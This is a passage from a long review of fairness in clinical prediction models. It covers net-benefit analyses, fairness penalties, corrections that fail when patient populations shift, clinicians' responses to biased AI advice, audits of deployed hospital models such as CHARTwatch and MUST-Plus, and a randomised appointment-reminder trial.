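Here N is the size of the group, π is the share who would develop the disease without treatment, λ is the share of cases that treatment prevents, and t is the risk threshold for offering it. TP and FP are the numbers of people the model flags correctly and wrongly. A group free of the disease scores 1, and a group in which everyone gets it and nobody is treated scores 0. The usual formula for net benefit omits 1 − π, so every group scores 0 when nobody is treated, even if one group has far more disease than another.

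The researchers tried this on 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their model referred people with at least a 15% risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years to a diet and exercise programme. At that threshold, about six unnecessary referrals cancel out one correct referral in the formula. The researchers assumed the programme prevents 58% of cases in every ethnic group. The scores below are per 10,000 people.

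| Ethnic group | Nobody referred | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The gap between White and Asian participants narrowed from 421 to 373, although the researchers had imposed no fairness constraint. Diabetes was about three times as common in the Asian group, so an accurate model directed more of the help to that group. When ethnicity was left out of the model, the Asian group lost 32 of its 55 points because the model underestimated the group's risk. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but only by harming both groups with unnecessary referrals. Critics of fairness metrics call narrowing a gap in this way "levelling down".

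These figures come from stored data and assume that everyone the model flags takes part in the programme. That assumption matters less here than in the invented ward example, because Asian people would have to take part at roughly an eighth of the White rate before the gap widened. An accurate model can therefore reduce a disparity when the disease is much more common in the worse-off group, even if staff or patients respond unequally. In the ward example, group B's risk of death was only slightly higher, so the unequal response decided the result.

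Scarce resources complicate the choice of threshold. In a lung cancer model for 480,488 participants, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allowed scans for only 3% of people and looked for the best combinations of one threshold for the most deprived fifth and another for everyone else. Across those combinations, the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 points per 10,000 people, while the overall benefit varied by only 0.8. Favouring the most deprived fifth would therefore have reduced the overall benefit very little.

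### When equal accuracy is the wrong target

Differences in risk also make equal accuracy an unreliable sign of fairness. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) asked how the best possible model would perform, meaning one that uses all the information its inputs contain about the outcome. They considered six ways in which groups can differ. In one, patients with the same test results face the same risk whatever their group, but one group has more patients with worrying results. In another, the disease is equally common in both groups but produces different symptoms. Even the best possible model was not guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of the six cases.

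The first ward alert's scores were correct in each group, but its sensitivity was 75% in group a and 50% in group b because more patients in group a had the high score of 18%.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking for this by reweighting the whole population to match one group's mix of patients. If 10% of patients have the high score, as in group b, the alert catches 18 of the 36 patients per 1,000 who deteriorate. Sensitivity is 50%, the same as in group b, so the mix of scores explains the whole gap.

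The researchers acknowledge that this check has limits. It assumes that the data represent the patients the model will serve and that the labels are sound. A model that predicts badly from the same inputs for everyone can also pass, because it may show no unexplained gap. The experiments used simulated data and US census records, with tasks such as predicting who earns more than $50,000. They support the mathematics but don't show how often this explains gaps in hospital models.

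Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) argue in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* that developers too readily treat any difference between groups as bias. Age, for example, affects both a patient's prognosis and which treatments are suitable. A model that recommended the same treatment at the same rate for patients of 30 and 90 would satisfy statistical parity, but its recommendations would be bad medicine. They raise a similar objection to counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to stay the same if only the patient's sex or race changes. If a patient's recorded sex is changed and every other measurement is left alone, the new record may describe a person who could not exist.

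Their other objection is that equalising a model's performance can hide the problem that most needs attention. Studies in Singapore found worse breast cancer outcomes among Malaysian women than among women of other ethnic groups. Further investigation traced this to later diagnosis, because Malaysian women were more reluctant to seek examination and treatment. Knowing the cause suggests ways to help these women reach a clinic sooner, which adjusting a prediction model would not have done.

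People can also use "clinical difference" to excuse bias. Liu and colleagues discuss a US calculator that predicts a higher risk of failure for kidneys from Black donors, which leaves fewer of those kidneys eligible for transplant. Some researchers think genetic factors justify the difference. If so, Liu and colleagues say, the calculator should use those factors instead of race as a stand-in. More generally, a developer who defends a gap as medically justified should be able to name the cause and measure it.

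Recent work has moved closer to this position. In September 2026, *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* defined fairness as the absence of systematic, unsupported differences in errors at the threshold clinicians will use. The paper's reason is that a missed diagnosis and a false alarm do different kinds of harm, and requiring equal numbers in general doesn't account for this. Someone must still decide which differences have enough support.

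### Forcing the metric

If accurate models naturally perform unequally, training them to perform equally should make them less accurate. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, measured this loss on a scale that few later studies have matched. They used records from 198,644 patients at Stanford, insurance claims from about 8 million people, and data on 26,170 intensive-care patients in MIMIC. The models predicted death, long stays or readmission. For each of 25 combinations of dataset, outcome and patient characteristic, they trained models with six kinds of fairness penalty at ten strengths each, for a total of 1,500 settings.

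The penalties usually improved the metric they targeted. But with few exceptions, the stronger the penalty for unequal error rates, the worse the model performed within every group. The scores also tended to become less well calibrated. For readmission at Stanford, a penalty meant to equalise scores across age groups among patients who were later readmitted also shrank the statistical parity gap from 0.041 to 0.001, but it made the model much less accurate at every age. The same kind of penalty, applied to men and women, widened the difference it targeted from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at its strongest setting.

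The penalty worsens calibration because it pulls the groups' scores together even when their risks differ. In the first ward example, 6% of group a and 3.6% of group b deteriorated. A model forced to give both groups the same average risk might settle on 4.8%, which is too low for group a and too high for group b. The hospital could also reach equal sensitivity by detecting fewer deteriorating patients in both groups, which could mean fewer deaths prevented.

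There were exceptions, such as one penalty that raised the AUROC of readmission predictions for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Pfohl and colleagues also caution that their way of adding penalties may exaggerate the losses compared with methods that treat fairness as a strict constraint. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, which classed every correction applied during training as effective. A correction can improve the targeted metric while making the model worse for everyone, and a study that measures only that metric can still report success.

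In a 2022 follow-up, Pfohl and colleagues compared models by net benefit. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that they advised against building fairness into training and recommended training the model for accuracy, then calibrating the decision thresholds. This is sound advice if the threshold reflects the point at which treatment does more good than harm. Moving thresholds only to equalise a metric causes the same problem seen in lung cancer screening.

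Better data, the other common answer, help when a model has seen too few patients from a group or lacks information that would correct its estimates, as with ethnicity in the diabetes model. More elaborate training is not always necessary. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also built a separate model for each ethnic group, adding data from similar patients elsewhere, and these models did about as well as a single model that included ethnicity. But more data won't make performance equal. The 2025 analysis by Pfohl's group assumed unlimited data and still found gaps.

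Research on medical images is mixed on whether making a model fairer worsens its performance. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) warns that enforcing equality between groups can worsen performance for all of them. But *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs* (2025) reports that bringing an image classifier's internal representations closer to human knowledge narrowed gaps by sex and age and improved performance on images from new sources, though too much of this adjustment reduced the gains. This suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable, at least while a model still has room to improve. It is unclear whether the technique would work on health records, which lack the visual features that people can point to in an image.

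### Corrections that fail elsewhere

A correction that reduces bias without reducing accuracy may still stop working when the patients change. In the standard demonstration, *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on 17,641 patients from general intensive-care units in MIMIC and tested it on 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units.

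Before any correction, accuracy differed between age groups by up to about 7 percentage points in both kinds of unit. The researchers then adjusted the model's output to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units.

| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | about 7 points | about 7 points |
| After correction | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

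A developer with data only from the general units would have reported a near-perfect result, but in the cardiac units the same correction made the model less fair than it had been without it.

The original gaps between age groups looked similar in size in the general and cardiac units, but they affected different people. The model worked worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other age groups in the general units, and better for them in the cardiac units. A correction designed to help them in the general units probably increased their advantage in the cardiac units.

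Schrouff and colleagues looked for what had changed between the units by comparing one type of information at a time, after reweighting the patients so that the factors influencing it matched. Cardiac patients were older and more often male (65% against 50%). After the researchers allowed for age and sex, five of the 30 recorded long-term illnesses still differed in frequency, and treatments differed too. These changes matter because equalised odds is sure to carry over only if the data the model uses follow the same pattern in both places for patients of the same group and outcome. Methods meant to preserve fairness typically assume that only one thing changes, such as the age mix.

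General and cardiac units treat very different illnesses, so this may be a harsher test than moving a model between two general wards. A second experiment compared two countries, using a model that identified skin conditions from photographs. In the United States, the largest gap in the model's performance between age groups was 1.05 points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points.

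Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will run, and observing the model there before it affects care. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (2026) proposes a technical remedy, which is to add synthetic patient records to the training data and train the model to rely on relationships that hold across settings. For now, a hospital has no good reason to assume that a correction developed elsewhere will work on its patients.

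### How clinicians respond to biased advice

A bias correction that still works once the model is in use makes care fairer only if it changes what staff do. Researchers have mostly studied how staff respond to a model's advice by using vignettes, which are written or filmed descriptions of invented patients. Vignettes let researchers assign advice at random and know exactly which patient details they changed, which is difficult on a ward.

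In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers varied his race and religion at random. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent.

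Some participants received no advice. Others saw the output of a language model, which the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The output was either a recommendation ("call for police help") or a flag noting a risk of violence. The table gives the results for clinicians. An odds ratio above 1 means clinicians were more likely to choose calling the police for the first group named.

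| Advice | Black vs White men | Muslim men vs religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Recommendation, biased model | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Flag, biased model | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the biased recommendations produced differences too large to put down to chance, in both clinicians and non-experts, so clinical training gave little protection. Clinicians who got recommendations from the unbiased model showed no such disparity. This comparison is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing mitigation, and it suggests that a fairer model can lead to fairer decisions when people follow its recommendations.

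The evidence that flags protect against bias is less certain. For Black men, the plausible range was 0.76 to 1.65 with biased flags and 1.06 to 2.25 with biased recommendations, so the ranges overlap widely. The stronger evidence is that clinicians followed the biased model's recommendations to call the police but showed no sign of following its flags. Ward alerts usually work like flags, so staff may feel free to ignore a biased alert, but they may also ignore a corrected one.

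Adam and colleagues note that stating race and religion explicitly may have put participants on their guard, so the lack of bias in decisions made without advice may not hold in practice. Choosing between police and medical help is also quite different from deciding on treatment.

In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues that was closer to hospital work, clinicians read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it, according to McKnight's Senior Living. An ordinary model made their diagnoses more accurate. Healthcare Dive reported that accuracy fell when the model was systematically biased, and that explanations of its reasoning did not significantly help. Explaining a biased model's answers to staff is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the model.

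Newer experiments give more evidence about when people follow AI advice, but less about differences between patient groups. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, gave 420 primary care doctors a psychiatric case and asked for a decision before and after AI advice. Doctors changed their minds more often when the advice contradicted them, especially when it favoured treatment. If that holds on wards, a correction that adds alerts for neglected patients may change care more than one that removes unnecessary alerts.

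*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how AI advice affects people reading tissue samples. The advice improved performance overall but led participants into errors they would probably not have made alone, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not detectably make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more serious. The finding on frequency is weak because there were few such errors to analyse.

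AI advice can also influence a doctor's decision without being accepted outright. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a randomised vignette experiment in which critical care physicians chose from a two-dimensional grid of treatments. The researchers recorded whether each choice matched one the AI had mentioned, was next to it on the grid, or was somewhere else. The share of alerts acted on is too simple a measure for decisions like these, because a doctor may move part of the way towards the advice. The patients were fictional, so the outcomes were simulated.

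One small trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), directly tested whether doctors use the same advice equally for different patients. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman reading the same script. They answered four questions about the patient's care, saw or requested advice from GPT-4, and could then change their answers.

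Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The physicians were more accurate for the Black woman even before the advice, contrary to an earlier study that used the same videos, possibly because a researcher was watching the physicians. They seem to have accepted the advice equally for both patients, so a difference in response like the one between groups A and B is not inevitable. But with only 25 physicians per video, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Because accuracy rose by about 18 points for both patients, the gap between them only narrowed from 16 points to 15.

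## Audits of models already in use

Experiments with invented patients can show whether doctors follow the same advice equally for a White man and a Black woman, but not whether staff on a real ward do. To find that out, researchers have to audit a deployed model, one whose output already reaches staff in routine care. These audits are observational, so researchers compare groups using whatever the hospital recorded, without assigning patients to a model or a correction. The 2019 audit of Optum's score concentrated on the model's predictions, as most later audits have. An audit in Toronto also followed what happened to patients after an alert.

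### CHARTwatch: from prediction to outcome

The general medicine service at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto treats about 4,000 inpatients a year, and roughly 7% of them die or move to intensive care. In 2017 the hospital began building CHARTwatch, an early-warning model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of either event. In *From compute to care*, their account of the launch, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) point out that few accurate models are ever used on a ward. From late 2020, staff received alerts about high-risk patients and followed a set pathway, which called for prompt reassessment and a plan of care but left room for clinical judgement.

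Unanticipated deaths on the ward fell by 26% overall after CHARTwatch launched, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *CHARTwatch reduces risk of unanticipated death by 26%* (2024). The evaluation, by Verma and colleagues, covered 13,649 general-medicine admissions before and after the launch. It also used 8,470 admissions to specialist wards without alerts as a comparison, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

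In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) checked whether the average result hid a group of patients that gained nothing. They compared patients by age, sex, homelessness, the material resources of their neighbourhood, and its share of racialised residents and newcomers. The hospital had no reliable data on race, language or gender identity, so the neighbourhood measures stood in for race and income. They are rough substitutes, because a Black patient in a mostly White area is grouped with the area's White residents.

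The researchers ran the model on records from before the launch to identify patients it would have flagged, so they could compare them with patients flagged after the launch rather than with healthier ones. They excluded people admitted with COVID-19 or influenza and people already receiving palliative or comfort care.

The patients in the two periods still differed, so Colacci and colleagues weighted them. For each patient they estimated e, the probability that someone with the same characteristics belonged to the later period. Each later patient then counts as 1 − e and each earlier patient as e. For example, if each period has 1,000 patients and they differ only in that more of the later ones are over 80, a later patient over 80 counts for less than an earlier one, and the weighted number of patients over 80 is the same in both periods.

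| | Before launch | After launch | e | Weighted, before | Weighted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 300 | 500 | 0.625 | 187.5 | 187.5 |
| 80 or under | 700 | 500 | 0.417 | 291.7 | 291.7 |

After weighting, 39% of the patients in each period are over 80. The method can balance only the characteristics that the researchers measured.

CHARTwatch's sensitivity was broadly similar in every group. Its specificity, the share of stable patients for whom it correctly raises no alarm, was lower among the oldest patients, so they had more false alarms. This isn't necessarily a fault, because older patients are more often at high risk, and the first ward alert showed the same pattern even though its scores were correct.

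After the launch, staff recorded vital signs more often in every group and prescribed more antibiotics. Prescriptions of glucocorticoids, a class of steroid, rose among residents of better-resourced neighbourhoods and of neighbourhoods with fewer racialised residents and newcomers. A direct test of the difference between groups would be needed to tell whether staff responded unequally, because nearly the same rise can be statistically significant in one group but not in another, especially if the second group is smaller.

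The largest change was among homeless patients, whose share with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. Other patients showed no significant change. The response pathway encouraged staff to discuss goals of care with high-risk patients, so it may have prompted conversations that homeless patients had previously missed. If so, a standard response to alerts reduced a disparity in care without any change to the model. Counting orders can't show whether the patients were better off, because that depends on how staff held those conversations and what the patients chose.

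Deaths in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. No group had a significant change in these deaths after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons, nor in total deaths or transfers to intensive care.

The study was too small to show whether every group benefited equally. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.1% to 1.6%, a study needs about 11,400 patients in each period. Verma and colleagues had 13,649 general-medicine admissions in both periods combined, and a subgroup such as homeless patients is a small fraction of that. Detecting a difference between two groups' improvements would take even more patients. There were also too few deaths for Colacci and colleagues to examine combined subgroups, such as older women in poor neighbourhoods.

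The fall of five non-palliative deaths per 1,000 patients may mean that five more people survived, or that five more died after they and their doctors had decided on palliative care, since this measure excludes those deaths. An alert that prompts conversations about resuscitation could plausibly cause both. Total deaths include palliative deaths, which makes the lack of a clear change in total deaths by group more important.

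The pandemic is the most obvious confounder, since the later period ran from late 2020 to mid-2022. Leaving out patients with COVID-19 does not remove the pandemic's effects on staffing, crowding or who came to hospital. Verma's comparison with specialist wards partly accounts for such trends. But the comparison between groups relied on general medicine's own past, so another change, such as a new outreach programme for homeless patients, could have produced the rise in code status orders.

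Colacci and colleagues measured sensitivity by group and looked for a reduction in deaths, but they had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts. If one group had benefited less, they could not have determined whether staff had ignored more of the alerts for that group. The review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* recommends recording how often staff accept or override alerts for each patient group, which would supply the missing data.

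### BE-FAIR at UC Davis

UC Davis Health in California uses a model to choose patients for a care-management programme, much as Optum's score is used. It uses health records and insurance claims to predict whether a patient will visit an emergency department or have an unplanned hospital stay in the next 12 months. Care managers review patients who score 60 or more and decide whom to contact, with advice from a primary care clinician.

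*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of equity, population-health and technology specialists reviewed this model. Their nine-step procedure includes studying the health system's history with local communities, checking which data are missing for whom, and comparing the model's performance between groups. For that comparison, they used data on 114,311 patients from the year to October 2021 and the patients' outcomes in the following year. The table shows the results for unplanned hospital stays at the threshold of 60.

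| Group | Hospitalised | Sensitivity | Flagged patients later hospitalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 39.2% | 20.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 35.1% | 25.2% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 30.0% | 20.5% |
| Least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods | 6.9% | 46.2% | 26.0% |
| Healthiest quarter of neighbourhoods | 3.0% | 27.1% | 17.9% |

A third of the Black patients the model flagged went on to be hospitalised, compared with a fifth of the White patients it flagged, which suggests that Black patients were sicker than White patients with similar scores. The team's calibration tests support this. The model underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic patients relative to White patients, and for patients in the least healthy neighbourhoods relative to those in the healthiest. But its sensitivity was highest for Black patients, so an auditor who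 checked only equal opportunity, which compares sensitivity across groups, would have concluded that the score favoured them.

Hispanic patients were hospitalised slightly more often than White patients, but the model identified a smaller share of the Hispanic patients who were hospitalised.

Gupta and colleagues also report slightly better calibration for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients, which seems to contradict these findings. The apparent contradiction arises because the developers trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without an emergency visit or hospital stay. Only a few percent of real patients have either, so the predicted risks are far too high for everyone. When a group has a higher actual risk than other groups at the same score, its risk is closer to the inflated prediction, so the model is better calibrated for that group in absolute terms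 even though it underrates the group's risk relative to others.

The model may underrate risk by more than was measured because of label bias, since a sick patient who can't get to a hospital counts as having had no event. UC Davis wanted to reduce unplanned hospital use and had already chosen it as the outcome to predict, so the team could examine the label but not replace it.

The team also dropped 31,470 patients, 21.6% of the original total, because a risk score or demographic detail was missing. They found no substantive difference between these patients and the rest. Still, a missing neighbourhood score usually meant that UC Davis had no address on file, so homeless patients were probably among those dropped.

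UC Davis changed its live programme. It trained outreach staff in how racism and other disadvantages affect patients' trust, had them call at different times of the month, and standardised how clinics collected data. It kept the threshold at 60, which it had originally chosen to suit the number of outreach staff. Gupta and colleagues say keeping the threshold also reduced potential bias for some groups, but an unchanged threshold can't by itself make a programme fairer than it was. They base their conclusion that BE-FAIR "improved fairness in implementation" on the changes themselves and give no figures for who was contacted or enrolled before and after, so it is unknown whether the changes had any effect.

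### Recalibrating a malnutrition score

Recalibrating the score is an obvious way to correct the errors at UC Davis. Researchers at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York tried recalibration on MUST-Plus, a deployed model that estimates daily how likely each inpatient is to be malnourished. Dietitians assess the patients with high scores. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's predictions with dietitians' assessments of 49,652 patients admitted to five hospitals in 2021 and 2022.

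MUST-Plus ranked Black and White patients about equally well, but it greatly overestimated the risk for nearly everyone. The calibration figures imply that a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 18% for women and 29% for men. The racial difference was much smaller, at about 26% for Black patients and 24% for White patients, but it was statistically significant because there were so many patients.

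These comparisons depend on the dietitians' diagnoses. The model's scores influence which patients dietitians see, so if dietitians examined low-scoring patients less thoroughly, they would have found fewer of the cases the model missed. An audit of a deployed model can therefore rely on labels that the model has influenced. Records from before its launch don't have this problem.

Liou and colleagues then tested logistic recalibration, which changes each predicted risk by the rule

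log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

where log-odds(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The number a moves all the risks up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. The researchers fitted the rule to the 2021 and 2022 patients and tested it on 17,278 patients admitted between January and September 2023. They appear to have fitted it separately for each group, since one rule for everyone would have left most of the difference between men and women in place. A hospital adopting the correction would then need to feed a patient's sex or race into the score.

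| | Original score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted risk | 19 points | 1 point |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 35% |
| Specificity | 74% | 93% |
| Flagged patients who were malnourished | 47% | 60% |

Recalibration made the predicted risks more accurate, and most of the differences between groups shrank or disappeared. But using the recalibrated score could have harmed care by missing more malnourished patients. Among the 2023 patients, 4,005 were malnourished. At these rates, the original score would flag about 3,000 of them and the recalibrated score about 1,400. Unnecessary referrals would fall from about 3,450 to 930. The recalibrated score flagged 27% of malnourished women, the group whose risks the original had overestimated most.

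The loss occurs because the scores were lowered but the threshold was not. Recalibration keeps patients within a group in the same order, so a lower threshold can flag exactly the patients the original score would have flagged. Liou and colleagues expect a lower threshold to help but leave testing it to future work. Mount Sinai would have to choose that threshold before using the recalibrated score, and it would determine how many malnourished women see a dietitian. The recalibration was done on stored records, even though the test patients arrived later than those used for fitting.

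### Moving thresholds in New York's public hospitals

NYC Health + Hospitals, the city's public hospital system, worked directly on its models' thresholds. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (2025), Mackin, Major and colleagues examined two models in its health record system, one that predicts urgent visits for asthma and one that predicts unplanned readmissions. They compared the share of cases each model missed across groups defined by race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The differences were largest by race and ethnicity for the asthma model and by insurance for the readmission model.

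The team tried two forms of postprocessing. One set a separate threshold for each group. The other, reject option classification, changes the decision only for patients whose scores are close to the cut-off, depending on their group. Before judging either method, the researchers required that differences between groups in missed cases fall below 5 percentage points, that any drop in accuracy be less than 10%, and that any change in the number of alerts be less than 20%. Only separate thresholds met all three conditions.

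Few studies in this literature limit the number of alerts, though a limit is sensible for a hospital with a fixed number of staff. The team could check all three conditions on stored data, so the result shows that the new thresholds would have made the rates of missed cases more equal across groups, but it does not show that fewer patients with asthma went to an emergency department.

### Models that hospitals buy

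UC Davis, Mount Sinai and St. Michael's could audit their models easily because they had built them. Hospitals that buy a model depend more on what the vendor publishes. Epic, a large American supplier of health record software, sells several prediction models with its system. Hundreds of US hospitals were using its sepsis model before independent researchers had evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. When they did, in 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

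Clinicians had not noticed, because they see alerts one patient at a time. They would be even less likely to notice that a model misses 40% of cases in one group and 30% in another.

Like CHARTwatch, Epic's Deterioration Index predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Epic reported its average performance but no results by demographic group, so outside researchers had to measure those themselves. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* covers 13,737 patients at eight Midwestern hospitals, a mix of urban academic hospitals and rural or community ones. The index performed unevenly across some demographic groups. The researchers also had trouble finding a usable threshold for any group, because catching more deteriorating patients meant many more false alarms.

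Their results also show that an audit's findings can depend on how the auditor counts scores. The index produces many scores during a stay, and an auditor can treat each one as a separate prediction or judge each stay once, typically by its highest score. The first method gave an AUROC of 0.759 and the second 0.685. An earlier, larger outside study found the reverse, with a higher AUROC per stay (0.821 to 0.863) than per score (0.768 to 0.780). Epic switched to counting every score in late 2022, arguing that this better reflects what clinicians see, and its own reported AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.710.

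Whether an audit counts every score or counts each patient once can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose patients in one group stay for ten days on average and patients in another for five. Counting every score gives the average patient in the first group twice as much weight, and long stays add many uneventful hours in which a low score is correct. Two audits of the same model could therefore disagree about which group it serves worse, even if neither contains an error.

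An audit's findings also depend on the outcome it uses. *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model in medical and surgical* examines how another warning score, recalculated every 15 minutes, performs in different groups of ward patients. The score predicts a combined outcome of death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care and rapid response team activity. If staff are slower to call for help for some patients, the score will seem to raise more false alarms for them than it actually does.

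### Better in every group, but not equal

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, by the model's developers, is the largest study of an early-warning score. It compared eCARTv5 with an earlier version and with two widely used bedside scores, MEWS and NEWS, using more than 130 million scores from nearly two million past hospital stays in three US health systems. eCARTv5 was the most accurate of the four in every age, sex and race group. It continued to perform well in a prospective study of more than 200,000 admissions.

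That is good evidence for choosing eCARTv5 over the alternatives, and few models have been tested on so many new patients. It is weaker evidence of fairness. If a new score had an AUROC of 0.85 in one group and 0.78 in another, and the old score had 0.80 and 0.73, the new score would be better in both groups and a hospital should prefer it, but the gap between the groups would be just as wide. The prospective study also tested the model's predictions, not how clinicians responded to them, and the developers say only that using the model could improve outcomes.

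Few other recent audits get as far as Colacci's. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, covers 121 studies, of which 21 reached prospective deployment or clinical use. Only 16 of the 121 addressed equity in any way, including Colacci's. The emergency-care review found only one study that reported both ranking accuracy and calibration by group, and none that set a minimum standard for each group in advance.

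Palliative care also shows why auditors can't treat all errors alike. *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (2023) examines a model designed to prompt palliative care consultations, comparing patients at three urban hospitals by age, race, ethnicity, insurance and socioeconomic status. For the ward alert, underestimating a group's risk is usually more dangerous. With this model, overestimating it could lead doctors to raise the subject of dying too early, and patients who already distrust the hospital may think it is giving up on them.

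### What happened to the corrections

The audits found unequal performance in several models that staff were using, but that is a different matter from finding a correction that helped.

| Model | Correction or change | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| CHARTwatch | No correction; a standard response to alerts | Live use, before and after |
| UC Davis risk model | New outreach practices; same threshold | In live use, but effect not measured |
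| MUST-Plus | Recalibration | Stored records |
| NYC Health + Hospitals models | Separate thresholds for groups | Stored records |
| Epic Deterioration Index | None | Not applicable |
| eCARTv5 | None | Not applicable |

Even if Mount Sinai or New York's public hospitals had switched on their corrections and kept auditing, it would have been hard to tell whether the corrections caused any reduction in the gap. Patients, staffing and treatments change from year to year, and according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a before-and-after evaluation can't separate such trends from a model's effect. To find out, researchers would also need data on similar patients who received care under the uncorrected model during the same months.

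## Randomised trials and before-and-after studies

A randomised trial provides that comparison. Researchers assign patients at random to different versions of care, so the groups, called the arms of the trial, differ at the start only by chance, and any change in staffing or treatment during the year affects all of them. If their results later differ by more than would be expected by chance, the cause is whatever the researchers varied.

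A trial that switched the ward alert on for half the patients would test the combined effect of the model and the staff's response. A trial that showed every alert but sent a specialist nurse to only half of the flagged patients would test the effect of sending the nurse. Scoring half the patients with the original model and half with the corrected one would test the correction. The gap in deaths between Black and White patients could narrow in any of these trials, but only the last could show that the correction had narrowed it.

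Hospitals have run trials in which a racial gap narrowed even though both arms used the same model. The best examples concern missed appointments.

### Phone calls at MetroHealth

Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, counts 52 studies published since 2010 that try to predict which patients will miss an appointment. Missed appointments are a good subject for trials because they are common, clinics record them the same day, and a reminder costs little.

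MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland, ran its trial between January and September 2022. It trained a vendor's model on local records to estimate each patient's risk of missing a visit, without using race as an input. Flagel notes that the team, led by Yasir Tarabichi, checked the model's calibration separately in Black and White patients before using it. The trial included adult internal medicine patients with a risk of at least 15%. Schedulers phoned a random selection of them and offered transport or a telehealth visit to those who mentioned an obstacle, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023). The rest got standard care.

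| No-show rate | Phone calls (2,858 patients) | Standard care (2,982 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 33% | 36% |
| Black patients | 36% | 42% |

The published summary has no separate rate for White patients, but the change in the gap between Black patients and everyone else follows from these four numbers. If b is the share of Black patients in an arm, then

gap = (rate among Black patients − overall rate) / (1 − b)

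If b is the share of patients who were Black, the gap is 6 / (1 − b) points under standard care and 3 / (1 − b) points with phone calls. The calls therefore halved the gap, as long as b is the same in both arms. For example, if half the patients were Black, the gap fell from 12 points to 6. Rounding makes this estimate imprecise, since the 6 could be anything from 5 to 7 and the 3 anything from 2 to 4.

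The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the rates for Black patients cover everyone assigned to each arm. The university's account compares "Black patients who received phone calls" with those who did not. If "received" means that the patient answered, the groups being compared are no longer the randomised ones, and people who answer the phone may be more likely to turn up anyway.

This could produce the whole result. Suppose the calls do nothing, and 42% of Black patients miss their visit in both arms. In the phone arm, 60% answer, and 36% of those miss the visit. Of the 40% who don't answer, 51% miss it. If only the patients who answered are compared with everyone under standard care, the rates are 36% and 42%, the same as the published figures. Tarabichi said that minority patients were more likely to pick up. That might explain why the calls helped Black patients more, or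 it might have distorted the comparison.

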